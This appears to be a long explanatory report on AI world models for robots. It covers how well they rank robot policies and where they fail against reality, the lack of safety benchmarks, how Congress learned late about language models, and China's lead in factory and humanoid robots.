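*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot, on its own, answer some questions about what would have happened under a different decision, whatever its size or the amount of its data. For example, suppose a boat misses its mooring because of a current that nobody could see. An accident investigator would want to know whether the boat would have done better at half throttle in the same current, because the answer separates a bad decision from bad luck.

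The paper also offers a partial remedy that needs no retraining:

estimated outcome = what happened + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

Say the model predicts that the boat will travel 10 metres at full throttle and 5 metres at half throttle. The boat actually travels 7 metres at full throttle, so the current pushed it back 3 metres. The estimate for half throttle is 7 + (5 − 10) = 2 metres. This works as long as the current pushes the boat about equally in both cases. It fails if one throttle setting would have sent the boat into a rock.

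In four simulators, the method raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. In a fifth, which simulated an underwater vehicle, it did about as well but needed sixteen times more data. Real machines would be a harder test, because the method is weakest at handling collisions and sudden slips, which are common in the physical world.

### Where world models already help

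World models are much better at ranking robot policies than at explaining why they fail. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) tested a world model made by their employer, the video-generation company Runway. They ran eight policies for a single robot arm inside it, using tasks from RoboArena, a public collection of tests on real robots. About ten people graded each of the 1,450 simulated attempts on how far the robot got. The policies' average simulated scores correlated at 0.95 with their real scores, and the simulation correctly identified the best and worst policies.

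Runway has an interest in this result, but others have found similar results. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, also for eight policies, over 4,188 simulated attempts. *WorldGym* (2025) had already found that rankings in a world model matched those on real robots.

These figures are much higher than the 0.597 in the October test. That test did not include Runway's model, so a better world model may partly explain the gap. The choice of policies probably matters too. Runway's eight ranged from strong to weak, while three of the October five were the same policy trained on different amounts of data, and those may be harder to tell apart. Runway also averaged each policy's results over many tasks before comparing them, which lets errors on individual tasks cancel out. The October researchers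 calculated a correlation for each task first. Chance alone cannot explain their low figures, because the rerun of the simulator scored 0.942 by the same method.

Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with the real ones. Imagine three policies that succeed 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time, while a world model predicts 80, 88 and 96 per cent. The correlation is exactly 1 because the predictions rise in a straight line with the real rates. But the worst policy looks ready for use even though it fails 70 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues state that they tested the ranking of policies, not the prediction of success rates.

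A good ranking can still save a developer a lot of time, because they can try ten policies in simulation and only the best two on a real robot. The model doesn't need to be very accurate for this. According to the robot maker 1X, if two policies' real-world success rates differ by 15 percentage points, a world model with 70 per cent accuracy can pick the better one 90 per cent of the time.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) examined what makes a world model good for testing robots, using 324,000 simulated attempts across seven video models. It reports that staying consistent over long runs and responding accurately to the robot's controls mattered more than short-term realism. So the model with the most impressive videos may not be the best choice for testing robots.

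World models can also help train agents and robots. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside its own world model. Robots trained on demonstrations collected entirely inside a world model have handled real rigid and soft objects about as well as robots trained on the same amount of real data. GR00T 2 succeeded at least once on 40 of 50 unfamiliar tasks, which is still the most striking recent result on such tasks.

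### How a system can pass in simulation and fail outside

Engineers have long known about the simulation-to-reality gap, the drop in performance when a system trained or tested in simulation is used in the real world. Glare, dirt on a lens, a worn gripper or a person stepping in the way can disrupt a machine that worked well in simulation. Learned world models can widen the gap in ways that are harder to notice.

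One danger is using the same model to train and test a system. In Stanford HAI's July brief, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast on wet roads. If engineers then test the car in the same model, it scores well because the test has the same error.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Planning adds to this risk because a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to find those the model has wrongly rated highly. If a model mistakes one bad action in 100 for an excellent one, a planner that considers 500 bad actions will rank about five of them near the top of its list. A planner using a model that is right 99 per cent of the time can therefore choose bad actions much more often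 than 1 per cent of the time.

Generated training data can also leave out realistic failures. *MiraBench* (2026) describes world models that produce convincing but physically wrong examples for robots to learn from. A policy trained on these examples may behave unpredictably when a real failure occurs, because its training included no realistic ones. The October results make this more worrying, since the world models tested were particularly bad at reproducing the conditions in which policies fail.

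### Why no benchmark is enough for safety approval

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. Early video benchmarks measured picture quality, smoothness and how well a clip matched its description, none of which shows whether a bridge in the clip would stand up. Newer benchmarks come closer to an adequate test. WorldModelBench evaluates video generators as world models, and WorldArena measures both visual quality and usefulness for training, testing and planning robot behaviour. But models can still score highly despite poor physical reasoning, and different designs fail in different ways. A video generator may lose track of an object, while a model with explicit geometry may preserve the object but get its movement wrong.

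A broader survey supports the brief on this point. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Only four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result. Most of the others either grade predictions that no robot acts on, or grade a robot's success without showing whether prediction contributed to it.

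A robot that succeeds in all 50 of its test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs, engineers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. For dangerous situations, only simulation can provide that many, so engineers would still need to know whether the simulation is accurate.

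Models can also change after a test. Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original Physics-IQ scale in October 2025, but 12.7 when Rädsch and colleagues repeated the test with the same instructions in April 2026. An approval based on the first result would have been badly out of date by then. Companies could avoid this by keeping the tested version in use, but a regulator would have to require this and check that they comply.

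Engineers can still use world models in safety work, for example to find situations worth testing and then test them on a real machine. The brief objects to accepting the model's results alone as proof of safety.

### Could general models make world models less important?

A sceptic can accept that machines need to understand the physical world but doubt that this requires a separate kind of AI. General models have improved quickly at tasks that once seemed to require specialised systems, and they may also improve quickly at understanding the physical world.

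General models still make mistakes about what is in a picture. They showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. A robot that kept misjudging the position of a handle would be too unreliable to work in a kitchen.

However, misreading a picture is an error in perception, while a world model's special task is to predict what an action will do. Better cameras, more image training or a better general model might fix that error without a world model.

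*What-If World* gives the sceptic some direct support. The two highest scores went to Grok Imagine and Google's Veo 3.1, both general video generators. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2, which is designed for robots and vehicles, scored 32.9 per cent, but it is a small model, so the comparison was uneven. Still, if large general models learn physics as a by-product of making videos, the companies that already lead in AI could absorb the field, and world models would arrive as a feature of their products rather than as a second ChatGPT.

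LeCun wants a system to predict the consequences of its own actions, and a model can answer questions about a picture without being able to do that. He proposed JEPA as an alternative to generating every pixel, so he would not expect better video generators to gain this ability by themselves. Li emphasizes keeping track of a world over time. The July brief, which she co-wrote, suggests a test in which an agent moves an object, leaves the scene, and comes back to see whether the object is still where it left it. The brief argues that most general systems still cannot maintain a coherent environment in this way.

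These are good reasons to think the ability matters, but weaker reasons to think it needs its own line of research. A general model that passed Li's test would meet her requirement, whatever its makers called it. The brief describes a general-purpose world model, which could support reliable planning in many real environments, as an active research frontier.

The best evidence would come from comparing robots with and without a world model on the same tasks. Jena and colleagues found that only 11 of their 160 benchmarks explicitly compare world models with policies that go straight from images and instructions to actions. They conclude that researchers cannot yet tell whether world models make better robots. They propose measuring the benefit separately for each skill, since prediction might help a robot stack boxes but not open a door.

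## Did Washington ignore warnings about language models before ChatGPT?

The April warning also depends on Wald's account of what happened before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He recalls telling Congress about language models and says it ignored him. The record supports part of this. Stanford HAI taught a small group of congressional staff about the technology in August 2022, and OpenAI had mentioned text-writing AI to a House committee three years earlier, with little visible effect. Before ChatGPT, Washington had passed a national AI law, received a long report from its own commission and restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but most lawmakers weren't thinking about language models.

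### What researchers told Congress

The Decoder gives no date, committee or text for Wald's warning. Wald was then Stanford HAI's director of policy, and people in such jobs often meet lawmakers privately, with no transcript. The lack of a document is therefore no reason to doubt him, but without one, nobody can tell how specific the warning was or what he wanted Congress to do.

The institute's public research on the subject includes an August 2021 report by more than 100 researchers, most of them at Stanford, on what they called "foundation models". Developers train such a model once on a huge amount of data and then adapt it to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a leading example. The researchers warned that a flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it. They also included a chapter on robots. But the report ran to about 200 pages and its main audience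 was other researchers, so publishing it did not amount to warning Congress.

Congressional staff heard a short version a year later, at a three-day "boot camp" on the Stanford campus. The programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists 16 numbered sessions. In one of them, an hour on the first afternoon, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, who had led the 2021 report, taught the basics of foundation models, including their "expected and unexpected consequences". Other sessions covered deepfakes, China, climate change, classrooms and addiction, but none of the 16 was about robots.

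In *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), a summary Stanford HAI published two days after the event, Liang describes a race among technology companies to build giant models. Liang said companies had stopped releasing their data and kept the most capable models under private control. This is a clear, documented and sound warning from the institute to Congress, but it came less than four months before ChatGPT launched, which left Congress almost no time to act. It was also about secrecy and private power, and gave no hint that a chatbot would soon be widely known.

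The institute counted only 25 staff at the boot camp, and LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* found 24 in official travel disclosures. A 2019 boot camp on AI and cybersecurity had also drawn 24, so the two events together reached fewer than 50 people, in a Congress with 535 voting members. However, one 2019 attendee later joined President Biden's cabinet, according to VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*.

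In *Written testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019), then OpenAI's policy director, told the House Intelligence Committee that fake text, images, video and audio were becoming cheaper and easier to make. A few months earlier, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse.

Later that month Clark testified at a House Science Committee hearing on the social effects of AI. *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a summary by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), describes a discussion of bias, jobs and the economy. Clark was also well placed to answer members' questions about language models. The committee had held a hearing on AI in 2018, with Li and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the witnesses, and one of its subcommittees held another, *Trustworthy AI* (2022), two months before ChatGPT.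 Congress did hold hearings on AI, so the claim that Washington ignored warnings is right only in the sense that the hearings led to no rules for language models.

### What Washington had done by November 2022

| Date | Action | Connection with language models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | A law supporting research on fake media made by generative adversarial networks, then a leading way to make deepfake images | None. It named a different technique. |
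| January 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House AI office and ordered a framework for managing AI risks | Indirect. Its definition of AI was broad enough to include them. |
| March 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018 | Minor. It warned that AI could write original text for foreign propaganda. |
| June 2021 | A task force on a National AI Research Resource | Indirect. Universities needed more computing power to build and study large models. |
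| October 2022 | Export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China | Indirect but important. They covered the chips that train large models. |

None of these measures was mainly about language models, though most had some bearing on them. The Commerce Department justified the chip controls by citing Chinese weapons and surveillance. The controls have probably affected the development of language models more than any other measure in the table, though officials didn't need to foresee ChatGPT to impose them.

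The 2020 law on fake media shows that focusing on a specific technology can backfire. It was early, but it singled out a technique that newer image generators had largely abandoned by 2022. The National AI Initiative Act has aged better because it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". That definition covers both chatbots and world models, although Congress had neither in mind.

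The commission's report warned Congress that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", a message similar to Politico's headline five years later. It recommended doubling civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but Congress did not provide the money. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended the same figure. By then the leaders of the Senate's work on AI had heard the advice and agreed with it, so teaching them more about AI would not have solved the problem.

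Congress also listened to Stanford HAI on the request it had pushed hardest, a shared research resource. The 2020 legislation included a task force on the resource, and Li was a member. A pilot began in January 2024. That November, supporters were still making a last attempt to pass a bill for a permanent version before the session ended.

### The response after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, and hearings soon followed. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, told one hearing, "I'm used to hype cycles, but this one's real", Courthouse News reported. On 16 May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. OpenAI's written statement, which appears in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, explained language models in basic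 terms, comparing them to the auto-complete function on a phone.

That autumn, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "Insight Forums", where executives, researchers and campaigners briefed senators on subjects from copyright to elections. Wald told VentureBeat in August 2023 that congressional staff still had a "fairly significant" gap in knowledge but were keen to learn. Applications for that year's boot camp had risen 40 per cent.

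The White House moved faster than Congress. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and assigned tasks to federal agencies. Ho (2023), a Stanford law professor and an associate director of Stanford HAI, counted about 150 requirements in the order and told a House committee that the executive branch could not fully succeed without Congress. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

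Congress has since passed narrow laws, including one in 2025 against publishing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. By December 2026 it had not passed a comprehensive law on AI. Lack of understanding is only part of the reason. In June 2025, members of a House committee on China asked detailed questions about AI that automates AI research and about systems escaping human control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said this level of awareness "would have been unthinkable just months ago". That week the Senate was considering a bill that included a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI, which the article said showed no such awareness. A few days later, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt.

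### What earlier attention might have changed

Even if Congress had paid more attention, it would not have stopped ChatGPT and probably would not have predicted it. OpenAI released the chatbot as a free research preview and was surprised by its popularity. Developers had already been able to use GPT-3 for more than two years, and it had caused little public excitement.

Earlier attention could have shortened some of the later delays. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, published the risk framework required by the 2020 legislation in January 2023 but didn't add a supplement on generative AI until July 2024. If Congress had asked for one after the 2021 Stanford report, agencies and companies might have had it within months of ChatGPT's launch. More money for the research resource would have let universities examine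 large models independently as companies became more secretive. A duty to disclose training data would have been easier to introduce before so much money depended on keeping the data secret.

The European Union is a partial test of whether starting early helps. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first draft had almost nothing on general-purpose models. The Commission had not foreseen ChatGPT, but the EU already had a bill it could amend when the chatbot arrived. In 2024 it adopted the law with rules for general-purpose models. The United States had no comparable bill close to passing.

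This suggests that a general law already under way could have helped Congress more than an accurate forecast. A law would also have been harder to undo than Biden's executive order. But Congress did not pass one even after 2022, when AI was widely discussed, so a few more briefings in 2021 seem unlikely to have produced one.

### Why Congress learns late

For more than two decades Congress had its own experts to explain new technology. The Office of Technology Assessment studied a subject at a committee's request and set out the options without recommending one. In the early 1980s it was examining how robots would affect society and how automated factories would affect jobs. The office cost about $20 million a year, according to the Benton Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress cut off its funding in 1995, when the new Republican majority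 was looking for savings.

Members' own offices can't easily fill the gap. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who also have to answer constituents and follow every other subject from farming to defence. The person responsible for AI often covers several unrelated subjects as well.

Many staff therefore learn from outsiders. By 2024, Johns Hopkins, Princeton and Stanford were running AI sessions for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Microsoft and Google offer teaching too. One staff member's travel, hotel and meals for the Stanford boot camp came to about $1,618, according to a form that Wald signed for the House Clerk (2023). That is cheap for three days with leading scientists, but the host chooses the subjects and the speakers. At the August 2026 boot camp, the speakers at one dinner included Li and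 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies both sell world models, a conflict of interest that an office working for Congress would not have.

Congress has rebuilt some of what it lost. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, set up a team for science and technology assessment. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) credits this team with compiling more than 70 policy options on the semiconductor shortage and briefing committees before Congress passed the $280 billion CHIPS Act. This shows that Congress can handle a difficult technical subject when it wants to. But the team had existed for almost four years when ChatGPT was released, which weakens the argument that the 1995 closure explains the surprise.

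Supporters of the old office still want it back. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it needs only money. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million, and Representative Mark Takano's office was planning a new bill, Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. In 2026, Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* cited AI among the reasons to revive the office. Tudor (2026) made a similar case that October in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. Tudor and Warner (2019) had already argued for a modern successor in *The Congressional Futures Office*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes a smaller step, adding a unit to the audit agency's existing team to connect members with outside experts.

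A revived office might have helped with language models, but only if a committee had requested a study and members had read it. If the request had come when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the office could have finished the study before ChatGPT's release.

### What members know about world models

No survey appears to have asked members of Congress what a world model is, but hearings give a rough idea of their concerns. On 16 April 2026, six days before Politico published its feature, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes questions about chatbots handling government data, pornographic fakes, energy use, hacking and human extinction. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was pessimistic about rules of any kind, saying "I don't have faith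 in this institution". One member praised a company that used AI to speed up manufacturing, but the account mentions neither world models nor robots.

The account fits Wald's impression, but it covers only one subcommittee meeting. The members were also worried about serious existing problems, and a lawmaker may be right to spend an hour on AI and hacking rather than world models.

Stanford HAI's teaching has moved towards the physical world. Its *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a visit to the university's robotics centre and an hour-long session on robots, neither of which was on the 2022 programme. The boot camp took place two weeks after the institute published its brief on world models. The term "world models" does not appear in the timetable or the description of the robotics session, though the speakers may well have used it.

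### Does the comparison hold?

The case for preparing for world models now is mostly about time. People who understood language models were talking to Congress at least three years before ChatGPT, and Congress still spent much of 2023 learning the basics. World models could cause a longer delay, because researchers don't yet have adequate safety tests for them and NIST would need years to develop some. Amy Zegart argues in the Stanford HAI interview that changing course will become much harder once companies and armed forces have built these systems into their operations. If Congress prepares now and world models disappoint, it will have lost only a few hours of staff time and some research money, and better tests for robots would be useful anyway.

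The case against this view is that people remember Wald's warning about language models because it came true, and forget the ones that didn't. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because it expected virtual worlds to be the next major computing platform, and it has since lost tens of billions of dollars on them. The House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, when many companies were promising them within a few years. The bill died in the Senate, and the cars took much longer than promised. If experts announce ten technologies as the next big thing and one succeeds, a lawmaker can't tell beforehand which one to act on.

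In 2021, few members of Congress had any reason to think about language models, but by August 2026, as Zegart acknowledges, Congress and the White House were considering a more coordinated approach to physical AI. They already had robotics proposals before them.

The comparison is weakest on speed. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT the day it came out, but a company has to build, sell and install a robot before it can hurt anyone or replace a worker. That should give Congress years of warning. But generative world models are software and can spread as fast as a chatbot. If a world model does surprise Washington the way ChatGPT did, it will more likely be one that generates virtual worlds on people's phones than one that runs a household robot.

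## Is China ahead in robotics?

China installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined, and its companies make nearly all the humanoid robots on the market. Both leads are well documented. It is harder to say which country's humanoids do more useful work, because most still entertain crowds, greet visitors or serve as research equipment. In world models, a separate field, Chinese and American developers compete closely and neither side is clearly ahead.

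### Factory robots

Most factory robots are mechanical arms that repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same seam on every car body. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts them each year. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reported that China added 295,000 robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, and had 2,027,000 in use. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put China's share of new robots at 59 per cent in 2025.

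| Country | Factory robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | up 20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | up 12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | down 19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | down 1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | down 8% |

The Chinese total is about nine times the American one, but China has more than 100 million factory workers and the United States has fewer than 13 million. Relative to the size of their workforces, manufacturers in the two countries bought robots at about the same rate in 2025, roughly three per thousand factory workers.

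Chinese companies supplied only 55 per cent of the robots installed in China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations by foreign suppliers grew 27 per cent in 2025, compared with 15 per cent for domestic ones. Electronics factories installed the most robots, 96,400, while carmakers installed 78,900, a record for that industry. The International Federation of Robotics expects the Chinese market to grow 5 to 10 per cent a year through 2029.

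A welding arm doesn't need a world model, since it repeats the same task on every car. China's lead in these machines is indirectly relevant to the April warning because it gives Chinese companies many engineers who know how to fit a robot into a production line, and many factories where they can try out new kinds of robots.

### Humanoid robots

In 2025 companies shipped just over 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide. AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree of Hangzhou each shipped more than 5,000, while the US companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). Another research firm, IDC, counted even fewer American robots. It found that Figure, Apptronik and Agility Robotics shipped only tens of units and that Tesla's humanoid was still in internal testing, according to IT Brief Australia.

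Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the firm's total for the first nine months was more than 38,000. Every company in the table is Chinese.

| Company | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Market share, January to June | Market share, July to September |
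|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 31% | 26.1% |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5% | 5% |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Leju Robotics | 650 | 2.9% | not in the top five |
| Booster Robotics | not in the top five | – | 5.3% |

UBTech's share works out at about 3,200 robots in three months, compared with about 1,000 in the previous six months. The company is known for supplying car and electronics factories, but Infox.ru attributes its growth to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors.

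Other counts for the first half of the year differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) quotes a report that puts Chinese shipments alone above 40,000, which is hard to reconcile with the independent counts. The disagreement doesn't affect the ranking of countries. By IDC's count, companies outside China shipped about 1,250 humanoids in total, while AgiBot alone shipped more than 8,600.

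Chinese robots also tend to be cheaper. In January 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) gave starting prices of about $6,000 for a Unitree humanoid and $14,000 for one from AgiBot. Tesla hoped to sell its robot for $20,000 to $30,000 once it reached mass production. The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because Unitree's cheapest model is the size of a child and suits research and shows better than heavy work. The average price across the market fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, according to Koetsier.

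### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026, three days before Politico published its feature, people and humanoid robots ran a half-marathon in parallel lanes in Beijing. A robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, completed the 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon in March, according to *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026).

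Another Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, finished ahead of Lightning in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But the scoring favoured robots that navigated themselves, so Lightning won the championship, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Two more self-navigating Honor robots took second and third place, in about 51 and 53 minutes.

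More than 300 robots from 102 teams took part in the half marathon, according to *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026), a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Only 47 teams finished, 29 with remote-controlled robots and 18 with autonomous ones. The organisers said about 40 per cent of the robots navigated by themselves, so people steered the rest. One robot fell over at the start and another hit a barrier.

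Even so, the robots had improved greatly in a year. In the first race, in 2025, some robots' heads fell off. Only 6 of the 21 robots finished, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

The race is good evidence about Chinese hardware. A robot that runs for 50 minutes needs motors that are light and powerful, joints that survive thousands of impacts, and some way to get rid of heat. Honor's engineers built their robot, Lightning, with legs about 95 centimetres long and a liquid-cooling system they had largely developed themselves. One of them, Du Xiaodi, told the Associated Press that the cooling and structural reliability might later be useful in industry.

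A robot's running performance is much weaker evidence that it can do useful work. A running robot touches almost nothing except the ground, which doesn't move. A robot packing boxes has to grip objects that bend, slip or get stuck, and a small mistake can spoil the whole task. In a Reuters report published by the Deccan Chronicle, experts said that industrial jobs require dexterity, a grasp of real surroundings and the ability to go beyond small, repetitive tasks. According to the report, Chinese companies were still struggling to develop AI software that would make humanoids as efficient as human factory workers.

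In its summary of the April warning, The Decoder used the race to illustrate China's progress in robotics. The race is a reasonable illustration of progress in legs and motors, but neither the finishing times nor the number of finishers can show how good a robot's world model is.

### Useful work

Counterpoint Research also sorted the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 by use. Entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 per cent, and service jobs such as guiding visitors for about 19 per cent. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots between them. Chinese factories installed about that many ordinary industrial robots every four days in 2025.

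IDC's figures are similar. Koetsier reports that 69 per cent of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier. TechNode, by contrast, reports that over 70 per cent of humanoids are in industrial or commercial use. Definitions may explain much of the gap, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance fits both the commercial and entertainment categories.

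Some Chinese humanoids are in regular use. AgiBot's G2 robots are on production lines at Longcheer, a consumer electronics maker, and Joyson, a car parts maker. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies through a project with the delivery company Meituan, which has moved from trial to normal operation. By the end of 2026, AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in Chimelong's amusement parks. But most projects in factories and warehouses are still experiments, according to Counterpoint's Ethan Qi.

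Wang Xingxing, the founder and head of Unitree, one of the leading companies, was blunter. He told the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026 that Unitree's humanoids were not ready for large-scale factory use. They were less efficient than people even at simple assembly and could not adapt to new tasks without retraining, according to Caixin's *Unitree Shares Decline as Founder Flags Limits of Humanoid Robots* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that Wang also forecast that the industry's "ChatGPT moment" would take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest.

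Unitree had gone public that week and its shares had risen 460 per cent. They fell 16 per cent on the day of the speech. Its founder had good reason to praise the product, so the admission deserves more weight than a similar remark from a competitor. It also fits the poor results of world models in tests that made small changes to a scene.

US companies have far fewer humanoids at work, but some have published details of what the machines did. Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had spent about 1,250 hours on one narrow task, loading sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They had handled more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour, and helped build more than 30,000 cars. The same month, Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't include what the work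 would have cost with people or conventional machines.

The United States has much more experience with robots that don't look like people. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, though most of its robots are wheeled machines that carry shelves or parcels through warehouses built around them. Driverless taxis have a harder task because they have to deal with whatever appears on the road. By the end of 2025, both Waymo, Google's sister company, and China's Baidu were providing hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week.

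China has many more humanoid robots in workplaces than the US, but it isn't clear that each one does more work. No public test appears to have given Chinese and American humanoids the same factory job. A fair test would measure how many hours each robot worked without help, how often it failed and what each finished task cost, none of which shipment figures show.

### Government support

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes "embodied AI" a national priority. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the aim is to direct AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of economic growth. The plan also calls for faster development of humanoids. A Chinese roadmap from 2025 had already prioritized world models, so the government is backing the AI as well as the robots.

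Reuters reported in May 2025 that the Chinese state had allocated more than $20 billion to humanoid robotics over the previous year. That is a lot for an industry whose worldwide sales IDC puts at just over $740 million in the first half of 2026. But allocated money may take years to reach companies, and some never does, so the $20 billion is better evidence of the state's ambition than of its spending.

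The government also helps find customers. Its "validate one, deploy many" programme aims to prove a use for robots in one place and then repeat it in others. This could help with a common problem in robotics, where a company runs a successful trial and then has to start almost from scratch with the next customer. At the August conference in Beijing, organisers launched another scheme, which will select 1,000 possible uses each year for free robot trials.

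Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits China's success in modernising its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The IFR represents an industry that benefits from such strategies, and China would probably have bought many robots without one, because wages were rising and it already had huge electronics and car industries. Still, the strategy gave companies a reason to expect support for years, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to build a factory for robot joints.

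Public support makes the shipment figures harder to interpret. Government data centres are among the main buyers of humanoids, and people there operate the robots to record training data. That data may be valuable, but these sales don't show that private companies find the robots worth the money.

### Fears of a bubble

In November 2025, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. It said the country had more than 150 makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries, and worried that very similar products would flood the market and crowd out research.

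The sales figures partly support that concern. Chinese customers bought about 78 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Many of the private buyers rent the robots out for shows, a business that could shrink once the novelty wears off. Universities and research institutes, which make up much of Unitree's customer base, will keep buying, but their number is limited.

The leading companies are nevertheless doing well. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot's revenue for the first half of the year was close to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), nearly twice its total for 2025, and it had built 20,000 humanoids by September. A state newspaper published these figures, which come from the companies,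 but Unitree's are from its financial report as a listed company.

Forecasters have become more optimistic too. In April, IDC (2026) predicted that annual shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030, and by the end of September it had raised the figure to 750,000. This increase of almost half in five months shows strong momentum, but also that demand in 2030 is very hard to predict.

Investors are enthusiastic about American humanoid companies too. They valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, a year in which IDC estimated that it shipped tens of robots. If humanoids disappoint, American companies could run out of money as well.

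A crash would not necessarily end China's lead, either. Its solar industry has been through repeated gluts and bankruptcies, and the surviving companies still dominate the world market. Something similar could happen with humanoids if the failed companies left behind trained engineers, cheap parts and half-empty factories for the survivors to use.

### Who leads in world models?

The Institute for Security and Technology's July report credited China with a "state-backed lead" in the next frontier of AI as a whole. China does have state backing and a lead in making robots, but the evidence doesn't support such a broad claim for world models.

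American companies have an especially wide range of systems. Genie 4 and Marble generate scenes, Runway's model is for testing robots, and Nvidia's GR00T 2 is for controlling them. Waymo announced a driving simulator based on Genie 3 in February 2026, so at least one American operator of physical AI already has a world model from a sister company.

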